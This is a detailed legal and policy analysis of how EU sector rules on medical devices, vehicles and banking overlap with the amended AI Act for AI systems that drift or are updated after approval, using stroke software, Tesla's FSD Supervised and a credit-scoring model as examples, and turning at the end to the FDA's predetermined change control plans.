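# When sector rules and general AI law both govern an AI system that changes after approval

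## What changes after approval, and the two kinds of law that apply

Many products that can injure people need approval before anyone may sell them. An assessor checks that a heart monitor or a braking system meets the rules, and the manufacturer then sells copies of the approved version. This arrangement works less well for artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system may behave differently a year after approval. In medicine, road transport and banking, both the sector's own rules and a general law on AI can apply to such a system. The main example of a general law is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026.

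The problem is clearest in medical-device law. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this law rests on the assumption that an assessor can establish safety and effectiveness at a fixed moment, and that performance stays stable afterward. That is roughly true of a hip implant. For AI software, the assessor measures an error rate for one version of the program on one collection of cases. If the program or the cases change, that rate may no longer be accurate, even if nobody has broken a rule.

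### Three systems that do not stand still

Hospitals use software that analyzes a brain scan in seconds and flags a suspected stroke, such as a bleed or a blocked main artery, sometimes before a radiologist has opened the images. Stroke treatment is urgent, and many companies now make this kind of software. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* counts 214 medical-imaging AI applications with regulatory approval in the United States or Europe. Of these, 73 concern neuroimaging, and more than half of those assess stroke.

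Tesla introduced its driver-assistance system in Europe as FSD Supervised (for "Full Self-Driving"). The system takes over many driving tasks while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of tests. The cars receive new versions by wireless download.

The last system is a credit-scoring model, which is common in banking. It estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. Suppose the bank retrains it each quarter on the latest repayment records. An applicant whom the bank refused in March may then get the loan in April with the same information.

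### Where the change comes from

A system may learn in use, adjusting its own parameters as new cases arrive without anyone releasing a new version. This is rare in approved products, though it is what most people picture when they hear of adaptive AI. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, an October 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer care, classes most medical AI now in use as "locked". In 2020, *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* reported the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) long-standing definition of a locked algorithm as one that always returns the same result for the same input and does not change with use.

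Learning in use is rare partly because of regulators. China's device regulator does not allow it, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A maker that changes the algorithm must normally submit it for a new review. A maker that only adds training data must submit for a new review if there is a statistically significant difference in performance from the last registration. Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

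Far more often, the maker or one of its suppliers updates the system. The bank's quarterly retraining counts as an update, even though the model learns from new data, because somebody decides when the new version replaces the old one and can test it first, which is not possible when a system learns in use.

RDW assessed and approved an update of this kind to Tesla's system in November 2026. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that one change reduces the margin by which the software may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), adds that the changes are delivered over the air, that RDW found no adverse effect on the driving, and that it left the original approval unchanged. The car may now drive more slowly on the same road, but it is legally still the product that RDW approved in April.

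Finally, the software may stay the same while the conditions in which it is used change. A hospital may begin to serve an older population, a city may repaint its cycle lanes, or a recession may hit borrowers. Lee and colleagues cite models that predict acute kidney injury, in which researchers have documented "calibration drift". The predicted risks gradually stop matching the rates at which patients fall ill, even though nobody has retrained the models. Stroke software is vulnerable to the same problem. The accuracy of tools that look for blocked arteries can depend on how common the condition is and on who the patients are, according to *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection*.

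This weakens the case for freezing the software. Locking an algorithm gives the regulator a stable product and rules out unforeseen changes from self-learning. But *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that a locked algorithm is not inherently safer, and may do more harm than an adaptive one if its training data are out of date. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* also warns that requiring a new application for every improvement makes the procedure long and delays corrections.

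### Drift, in a little notation

These changes are usually called drift. X is the system's input (a scan, a camera image, a loan application), Y is the correct answer (a stroke or none, a clear road or an obstacle, repayment or default), and f is the system itself, which predicts Y from X. P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. Their product is the joint distribution, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X), which describes how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs where the system is used.

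An approval test measures the errors of one f under one P(X,Y). Any of three things can then move:

- P(X) changes. A hospital buys a new scanner, and its images look unlike any in the stroke software's tests.
- P(Y|X) changes. Interest rates rise, and borrowers with the same income and the same debts default more often than before.
- f changes. An update arrives overnight, and the car takes the same bend at a different speed.

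*Frouros* (2022), a paper on a software library for detecting drift, defines data drift as a change in P(X) and concept drift as a change in P(Y|X). *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes researchers for using the two terms interchangeably, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, which includes both. The narrower definitions are more useful for law because the two kinds of drift require different evidence. A hospital can tell that its scans look different without knowing the diagnoses, but it needs the diagnoses to tell that the same scans now mean something different.

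Concept drift is usually more serious than data drift. If the relation between inputs and answers changes, a model must also change to stay accurate, a point that *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) credits to earlier work by Kelly and colleagues. The same paper also reports an argument for taking data drift seriously, which is that errors on a once rare type of case start to matter when that type becomes common.

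The mix of cases a program sees and the relationship between its inputs and the correct answers often change together, which can make its results much less reliable even if nobody has touched the software. In a made-up example, a stroke program catches 90% of blocked arteries and wrongly flags 10% of clear scans. At a specialist centre, 200 of every 1,000 scans show a blockage, so the program raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, and about seven alarms in ten are right. The centre then starts to scan everyone who arrives feeling dizzy, and the number of blockages falls to 20 in 1,000. Now there are 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and fewer than one in six is right. The program's two error rates have not changed since approval, but the mix of scans has, and so has the chance that a suspicious-looking scan shows a real blockage. Doctors' earlier experience is therefore no longer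 a good guide to how far they should trust the alarm.

### Horizontal law and sector law

Horizontal law applies to AI in every sector. Sector law governs one kind of product or business, such as medical devices, vehicles or banks, and most of it predates the current interest in AI. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is horizontal. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Omnibus, amends it and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Most AI systems have no requirements under the Act. Its heavier duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says these include AI safety components of products, such as those in robot-assisted surgery, and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

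The Act's definition of an AI system allows for change after approval. The text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, works with some autonomy, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) defines adaptiveness as self-learning, so that the same input may later produce a different result. Under the guidelines, the word "may" means that a system can count as AI without this ability, so the Act also covers locked systems. Lee and colleagues use "adaptive AI" more broadly than the Act uses "adaptiveness", including updates that a maker schedules. Their broader meaning is more practical because most approved systems change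 through updates.

The Commission's guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, and they mention logistic regression in a passage on optimisation methods that fall outside the Act. Logistic regression is also the classic technique for credit scoring, so a bank with a plain scorecard could argue that it has no AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

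The Act divides most duties between two roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. A company that sells stroke software is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both, because the Act treats supply for one's own use as putting a system into service. A private motorist is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The split matters for drift because the hospital sees its patients change, while the provider controls the code.

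The check before sale also differs between fields. Under the AI Act, it is the conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. EU device law has its own conformity assessment. For some products, an officially authorised independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part.

Vehicles need type approval. An authority certifies a type of vehicle or component in advance, and the certificate covers every unit of that type. RDW issues about 50,000 a year. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, and the authority checks them once they are in use. Type approval works well when all units are alike and stay alike. When software changes after sale, checks after approval become more important. For Tesla's system, RDW has for now raised the manufacturer's mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly, according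 to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

Banking law relies less on certificates for individual products. Supervisors oversee the institution, and the institution validates and monitors its own models, a practice called model risk management.

### Conflict, duplication and gap

When two laws reach the same system, "overlap" is too loose a word for what can go wrong.

Two rules conflict in the strict sense when nobody could obey both. If one law orders a bank to erase a refused applicant's file after six months, and another orders it to keep the same file for two years so that an auditor can test the scoring model for drift, the bank must break one of them. Many apparent conflicts do not meet this definition. Suppose device law forbids a maker to change its stroke software before a notified body has reviewed the change, while AI law requires the maker to deal with a fault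 at once. The maker can comply with both by switching the software off until the review is over, though that may be a bad outcome for patients and a good reason to amend the rules.

Duplication occurs when two laws impose the same duty. For stroke software, device law and the AI Act each require documentation and quality controls, and Lee and colleagues describe the result as partly redundant. EU legislators have acknowledged the overlap. Article 2(13) of the amended Act allows limits on many of its duties where certain sector laws, including device law, already give equal or better protection. The Commission must first specify the systems and duties concerned, by 2 August 2027. Duplication wastes money and expert time, but it leaves the patient with at least one responsible party.

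A gap arises when nobody has a duty to deal with a risk. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to control the quality of their training data. But almost none of the Act's duties apply directly to vehicles, which are on a separate list in its annexes. If vehicle law had no rule of its own on training data, nobody would be legally required to control the quality of the data used to train a driver-assistance system, however dangerous the consequences.

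Missing guidance is a milder problem that is easy to mistake for a gap in the law. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's Medical Device Regulation with 76 standards and guidance documents. One difficulty it lists is a lack of guidance on how to keep validating an adaptive algorithm. The manufacturer of such a device still has a legal duty to monitor it in use, but has no agreed way to do so.

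## How EU law decides which rules apply

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies AI systems using Annex I, which lists product-safety laws, and Annex III, which lists sensitive uses of AI. The stroke software, Tesla's driver-assistance system and the bank's credit-scoring model can all count as high-risk under the Act, but different rules apply to each. The maker of the stroke software must comply with both device law and the AI Act. Tesla's system stays almost entirely under vehicle law. The credit-scoring model falls directly under the AI Act because it is not part of any product that EU safety law covers.

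### Products and safety components

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an independent third party to assess the product before sale.

The stroke software is a product in its own right. EU law treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device, and software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a notified body's assessment. Driver-assistance software is part of a car, so its classification depends on whether it is a safety component.

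A component qualifies as a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The Omnibus tightened this definition because legislators thought it was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) adds that a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience.

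Under Article 6(1b), a system that its provider calls a convenience is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of lane assistance, which a provider may intend only to make driving more pleasant but which can hurt people if it steers unexpectedly and causes a collision. Software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency is also a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

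The narrowing may therefore matter most where only property is at risk. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, although the definition of a safety component covers both. On a literal reading, a dishwasher's efficiency software that could flood a kitchen without hurting anyone is no longer a safety component.

For systems that change after approval, the most important part of the draft guidelines is the list of possible malfunctions, which includes wrong outputs, loss of service and "performance instability or drift". A provider therefore has to consider what happens if the system slowly gets worse over several years, even if it never fails outright. The European Commission also notes that an AI system supplied as a software update can be high-risk. Suppose a car's camera software only points out free parking spaces as a convenience, and an update then lets it park the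 car by itself. If the updated software malfunctions, the car could run over a pedestrian.

The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, two months before the Omnibus became law, and no final version seems to be out yet. The guidelines will not be binding, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. In the Commission's view, such a product still meets the condition about third-party assessment, because a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not determine its product's risk class. The Omnibus clarifies that manufacturers with this option keep it when the product contains high-risk AI. But they must then also follow harmonised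 standards, or the Commission's own common specifications, for all the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. The harmonised standards for those requirements are not ready. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

### Section A and Section B

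Section A of Annex I now lists eleven laws, including those on medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. Section B mostly covers transport (cars, tractors, aircraft, trains and marine equipment), but since July 2026 it has also covered machinery such as industrial robots.

For a Section A product, both laws apply. The provider follows the sector law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. A notified body that examines the stroke software as a medical device therefore also examines how the maker controlled the training data and how doctors can oversee the software. Notified bodies under sector law may do this work for now if they have already shown that they meet some of the AI Act's criteria, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

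Under Article 2(2), only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in a Section B product. Some rules on supervised test schemes also apply once the sector law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. Articles 102 to 109 insert short instructions into the sector laws, and most of the others concern transition and review. None of these provisions requires a carmaker to control its training data, monitor its system in use or report incidents.

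Article 60a, which the Omnibus added, lets member states allow tests of such systems in real conditions. The tests are meant to check the systems against Articles 8 to 15, even though those articles do not directly apply to vehicles. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission briefed member states in November on national testing frameworks for autonomous vehicles.

Article 2(2) exempts only high-risk systems, which has an odd result. A car's voice assistant is normally not a safety component, so the ordinary AI Act and its transparency rules still apply to it, but they do not apply to the software that steers the car. This makes sense only if vehicle law already provides the safeguards that the AI Act otherwise would.

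In the 2026 negotiations, the European Parliament proposed to move every law in Section A to Section B, including medical device law, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). The final text moved only machinery. The legislators cited the possible overlap between machinery law and the AI Act, and the particular nature of the sector.

### Annex III and the dates

Article 6(2) covers AI systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* lists the areas in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Credit scoring of individuals falls under essential services. No notified body takes part in its assessment, so a bank that builds its own model does the assessment itself. Banks can also meet some of their AI Act duties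 through the governance that banking law already requires.

Some systems in Annex III are exempt from high-risk status because they pose no significant risk, and their providers must document why. The bank cannot use this exception because it excludes systems that profile people, and a credit score is a profile of someone's finances.

The high-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

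Article 113 postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 43, on new assessments after a change, is in a later section, and Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in a later chapter, so all three have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The earlier date makes no practical difference, because these articles concern high-risk systems, and no system has that status until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates for incident reporting as well.

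A few systems fall under both annexes, such as a medical device that recognises emotions. The amended Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in the sector law. Article 113 has no matching rule on dates, so it is unclear whether such a device must comply by December 2027 or August 2028.

There is also an exemption for systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so the provider can go on selling new copies as long as the first copy was on the market in time and the design stays the same. A company that starts to sell stroke software in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. (Systems intended for public authorities, which might include software for some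 public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

This exemption gives the company a bad incentive to leave an ageing model alone. If the software gets less accurate as the patient population changes, the obvious remedy is to retrain or redesign the model, but a significant redesign brings the product under the high-risk rules.

### How the Act limits double work in Section A

The AI Act lets a company that must also comply with sector law combine some of the work. Under Article 8(2), the provider of a Section A product may merge the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation with the procedures that sector law requires. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for quality management. The maker of the stroke software, for example, can keep one risk file and add a chapter on the risk that its training data underrepresent older patients.

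These articles only merge the paperwork, and the provider still has to meet every requirement in both laws. Some duplication probably remains, since the legislators also gave the European Commission a new power to limit duties in order to reduce it. The Commission's draft guidelines therefore seem too optimistic in saying that such tools avoid "any possible duplication of compliance efforts". The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to use the three articles.

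Article 2(13) gives the Commission the new power, which it must use by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts (detailed rules that supplement a law). The Commission can limit a duty only if a Section A law already protects people at least as well as that duty does, and only if the AI Act's overall level of protection does not fall.

The power covers Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. It also covers Articles 17 to 25, whose subjects include quality management, record-keeping, corrective action and the duties of importers and distributors.

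The list omits Articles 43, 72 and 73, which are probably the most important ones for a system that changes after approval. Whatever the Commission decides, the stroke software will still need a new assessment after a substantial modification, and its maker will have to monitor it and report serious incidents. The list also omits Article 26, which covers a hospital's duties as a deployer.

However, limits on other articles could weaken these duties indirectly. Article 17 requires a quality management system that includes a monitoring system complying with Article 72. If the Commission decided that device law already covers this part of Article 17, Article 72 would still require the maker to monitor its software, but the assessor may no longer have to examine the monitoring arrangements as part of the quality management system. The monitoring plan is also part of the technical documentation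 under Article 11, which the Commission can limit too. If it limited both articles, the AI Act might no longer guarantee that anyone checks the plan before the software goes on sale. The Commission could also limit the duties to record and keep logs (Articles 12 and 19), although makers would often look for drift in those logs.

Something similar could happen to new assessments. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, an unplanned change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose the Commission limits the accuracy requirement in Article 15 for certain devices, and an update then makes the stroke software less accurate on small blockages. If the requirement no longer applies, the update cannot affect compliance with it. Article 43 would remain in force, but fewer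 updates would require a new assessment under it, and whether this one needed a review would depend on device law alone.

None of this should reduce protection if the Commission applies its two tests properly, but a broad duty is hard to compare with a specific one. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. A sector law may require only that a product remain safe throughout its life. That duty arguably covers feedback loops, but an assessor who follows it may never look for them. The Commission would have to decide whether the broad duty gives equivalent protection.

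The Commission does not have much time. After it adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. An act adopted on the last possible day might not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the rules for Annex I products apply. In the meantime, manufacturers would have to prepare for the full set of duties or risk relying on the exemptions.

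No draft of the delegated acts or the Article 8(2) guidelines seems to be public yet. The only new draft in the Commission news that Uuk covers on 24 November 2026 is a template for deployers who must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

### What machinery, aviation and vehicle law must take over

Section B could leave a gap in protection, depending on what the sector laws put in place of the AI Act's duties. The EU has given the three main sectors quite different instructions.

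| | Machinery | Aviation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the AI Act concerned | Chapter III, Section 2, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Chapter III, Section 2 | Chapter III, Section 2 |
| What the Commission must do | Adopt new rules that reflect them | Take them into account when it adopts certain rules | Take them into account when it adopts certain rules |
| Deadline | New rules must apply by 2 August 2028 | None | None |

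The instruction for machinery is by far the strongest. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on monitoring (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73). To avoid a legal gap, the legislators set the deadline for the same day that the AI Act's own rules for Annex I products start to apply, so the change should remove only duplicate requirements for robot makers.

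The transfer is incomplete, however. Machinery law does not have to reflect Article 43, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification will determine when a changed robot needs a new assessment. It does not have to reflect Article 26 either, so a factory using the robot may not have the duties of a deployer. There will also be a gap if the Commission misses its deadline, because Article 2(2) has already removed the AI Act's direct duties for machinery. The Machinery Regulation would fill part of that gap, since it already requires a notified body for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

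In aviation, the Commission only has to take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it adopts certain technical rules. The Omnibus added this instruction to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation law, so it now covers more kinds of rules but is no stronger than before. The instruction does not mention quality management, monitoring or incident reports.

Vehicle law has the same weak wording. Article 107 of the AI Act adds it to Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the main law on type approval, and Article 109 adds it to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which covers vehicle safety, including automated vehicles. Under both regulations, the Commission must take Section 2 into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI systems that are safety components. The Omnibus did not change this wording.

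That leaves the Commission much freedom. It has no duty to adopt such rules by any date. If it adopts them, it must consider the AI Act's requirement on training data, for example, but it could conclude that vehicle law needs no such rule. According to a recital of the Omnibus, the Section B laws will incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but recitals explain a law and do not create duties.

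Even if the prediction comes true, Articles 8 to 15 do not include the duties to monitor a system in use and to report serious incidents. For Tesla's system, those duties have to come from vehicle law and the conditions of the type approval, such as the monthly reports RDW now requires.

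## When an update needs a new assessment, and when it can be approved in advance

The AI Act has its own rule on changes after sale. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the provider has stopped selling it and a single hospital still uses it. The rule covers the stroke software and the bank's credit-scoring model, but not Tesla's driver-assistance system, because Article 43 is not among the few articles of the Act that apply to vehicles.

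### The test for a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines the term in one long sentence, which the Omnibus left alone. It comes down to four questions:

1. Has the AI system changed since it went on the market or into service? If not, there is no modification.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy? If so, it is substantial.
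4. Does the change alter the intended purpose that the first assessment covered? If so, it is substantial. If not, the provider can release the update without a new assessment.

Device law has a separate test for changes, and the maker of the stroke software must apply both, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains.

The provider has a lot of influence over which updates count as foreseen. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that describes many possible updates has more work at the start and fewer assessments later. A notified body can object if the maker of the stroke software describes its future updates too vaguely, but nobody outside the bank has to examine the credit model's assessment before the bank uses it. The bank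 could write that it will retrain the model "as needed" and later argue that it foresaw every retraining. That argument should fail, since nobody can assess a change that hasn't been described, but a supervisor would have to read the file to notice the vague wording.

The least clear word in the test is "affected". The most sensible reading is probably that a change affects compliance if it is large enough that the old assessment no longer shows that the system complies. The word cannot cover only changes that make the system break the rules, because a provider may not sell such a system anyway. But if it covered any difference in how well the system meets the requirements, even a small gain in accuracy would need a new assessment. Recital 128 of the AI Act refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and mentions a new operating system or software architecture.

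The Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide* to EU product rules supports this reading. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

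Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, as described in sales materials as well as the instructions. If the maker assessed its stroke software only for adults and then advertises it for children, it has changed the purpose without changing the code. Recital 128 suggests that this counts as "a change to an AI system", although someone could dispute this reading, because it treats a new purpose as a sufficient reason for a new assessment.

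### Where the test gives no clear answer

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it on existing employees who want a promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If these changes were not foreseen in the first assessment, the modification is likely to be substantial.

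The paper then describes smaller changes to the same software, for which the answer is less certain. The retailer might use the software for every job it advertises, or retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly change its accuracy across demographic groups. The retailer might also lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose language model with a newer one.

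The settings menu is probably the easiest of these. If the vendor tested the whole range of settings in the first assessment, it foresaw every choice within that range. If it tested only the default, the menu is weak evidence that it foresaw the other choices. Replacing the underlying model is the hardest, because it may alter every output and the vendor may know little about how another company trained the new model.

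The test also determines who is responsible. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that retrains the stroke software on its own scans could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties, including the new assessment. The original maker must then provide information and technical access, and the Omnibus added fines for not doing so. However, Schnurr finds that the hospital has no direct duty to tell the maker about the modification.

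Testing an update before its general release raises the same question. Suppose the bank lets a new version of its credit model decide one application in ten, to compare it with the old version. This could count as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests, but requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people concerned, which is a lot of procedure for a comparison that software companies run routinely.

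Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission listed them among its planned documents in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but neither a draft nor a final version seems to be public yet. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

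Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, along with an overview of where changes occur, such as in the model, its connected tools, its safety filters or human oversight. One precedent is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That law defines substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act, and the guidance applies the definition to software updates with worked examples.

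The paper also recommends that the rule normally exclude routine updates, so that companies do not delay improvements to avoid a new assessment. CERRE's project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all update their software often. The recommendation suits them, but it is reasonable as long as somebody checks the combined effect of the routine updates.

### Systems that keep learning

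Article 43(4) has a special rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this description to be detailed and to include the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

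A provider cannot know in advance what a learning system will learn, so in practice it has to set limits on how the system may change. The maker of the stroke software might specify that the software may adjust its alarm threshold only between two values, that it may train only on cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and that it returns to its last approved state if its error rate exceeds a certain level. Changes within those limits need no new assessment. Schnurr notes that changes beyond them could create new risks and would no longer be exempt.

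Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so the special rule probably does not cover the bank's quarterly retraining, in which people decide when to release each version. The bank does not need the special rule, because any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment already falls outside the definition in Article 3(23), whether or not the system learns by itself. The bank should still describe its retraining in the technical documentation. Otherwise, it will struggle to prove that it planned the changes.

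### When performance falls and nobody has changed the software

Most drift begins outside the software, when the patients or borrowers change but the system does not. On the wording of Article 3(23), such drift cannot be a substantial modification, because there has been no change "to an AI system". If the system learns in use, however, it changes even when nobody releases an update, and those changes can count as substantial modifications. Otherwise, the special rule in Article 43(4) would be pointless.

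Updates are harder to handle when several systems depend on one another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second program monitors patients after surgery and sounds the alarm sooner for those the first rated high-risk. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, under a plan the maker had declared in advance. The risk ratings become more accurate for elderly patients, but they no longer mean quite what they did when the monitoring program was validated. That program may now miss patients who are getting worse.

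Neither maker has made a substantial modification, because the recalibration was planned and the monitoring program has not changed. The Act does not make clear who the provider would be if the two programs were treated as a single system. The hospital connected them, and it may be the only party that knows both are in use.

Legal requirements still apply to a system as it ages. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 44(3), if a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. But somebody has to notice a decline in performance first, and the decline does not in itself lead to a new assessment.

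If the stroke software has become less accurate and the maker retrains it, the retraining changes the system and may well affect compliance. The law can therefore require a new assessment for the retraining even though it required none for the loss of accuracy. Providers can avoid this by describing the retraining in the first assessment.

### Systems already on the market

The grace period in Article 111(2) creates a similar problem. It exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment.

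The Act does not define a "significant change". Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that does not help much with older systems. The test for a substantial modification depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in the system's first conformity assessment under the AI Act, and on whether the change affects compliance. An older system never had that assessment and never had to comply. The test would need another baseline, such as the product's file under device law.

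The grace period gives companies a reason to leave an ageing model alone, but several things limit the effect.

Device law still requires the maker to deal with software that has become unsafe, so the grace period protects mediocre products more than dangerous ones. Because companies know in advance when the high-risk rules start to apply, a maker with a redesign planned for 2029 may bring it forward to June 2028, two months before the date for medical devices. The rule therefore encourages companies to rush changes before the date as well as to avoid them afterwards. A bank that stopped retraining its credit model would lose money on bad loans, probably more than it would save on compliance.

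The incentive's reach depends on whether retraining counts as a change in the design. If the maker keeps the same architecture, inputs and purpose and only adds newer scans, the design is arguably the same. On that reading, the incentive would affect only larger changes. If every retraining counts, the incentive is strongest for the products that drift most.

The argument is most convincing for products like the stroke software, where the maker does not bear the consequences of a missed stroke and hospitals may not notice a slow decline. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there can be no evidence on the size of the effect. An end date for every older system, like the 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, would remove most of the incentive. A rule that retraining does not end the grace period if it only restores the original performance would do the same.

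### The American change control plan

The United States has the most developed system for approving updates in advance. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, the FDA suggested it in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it a firm legal basis in late 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application.

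Section 515C requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore cannot get a weak product approved by promising that later updates will improve it.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published that August. An earlier final version came out in December 2024. It differed little from the draft, according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), except that it covered AI in general, not only machine learning. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance applies to all three main routes to the American market: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, and the De Novo route for new kinds of device with lower risk. The FDA also published *Predetermined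 Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft on plans for devices in general.

A plan has three parts, which Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, lists:

- The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change, and how far.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will make and test each change. It covers the collection of data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update to users.
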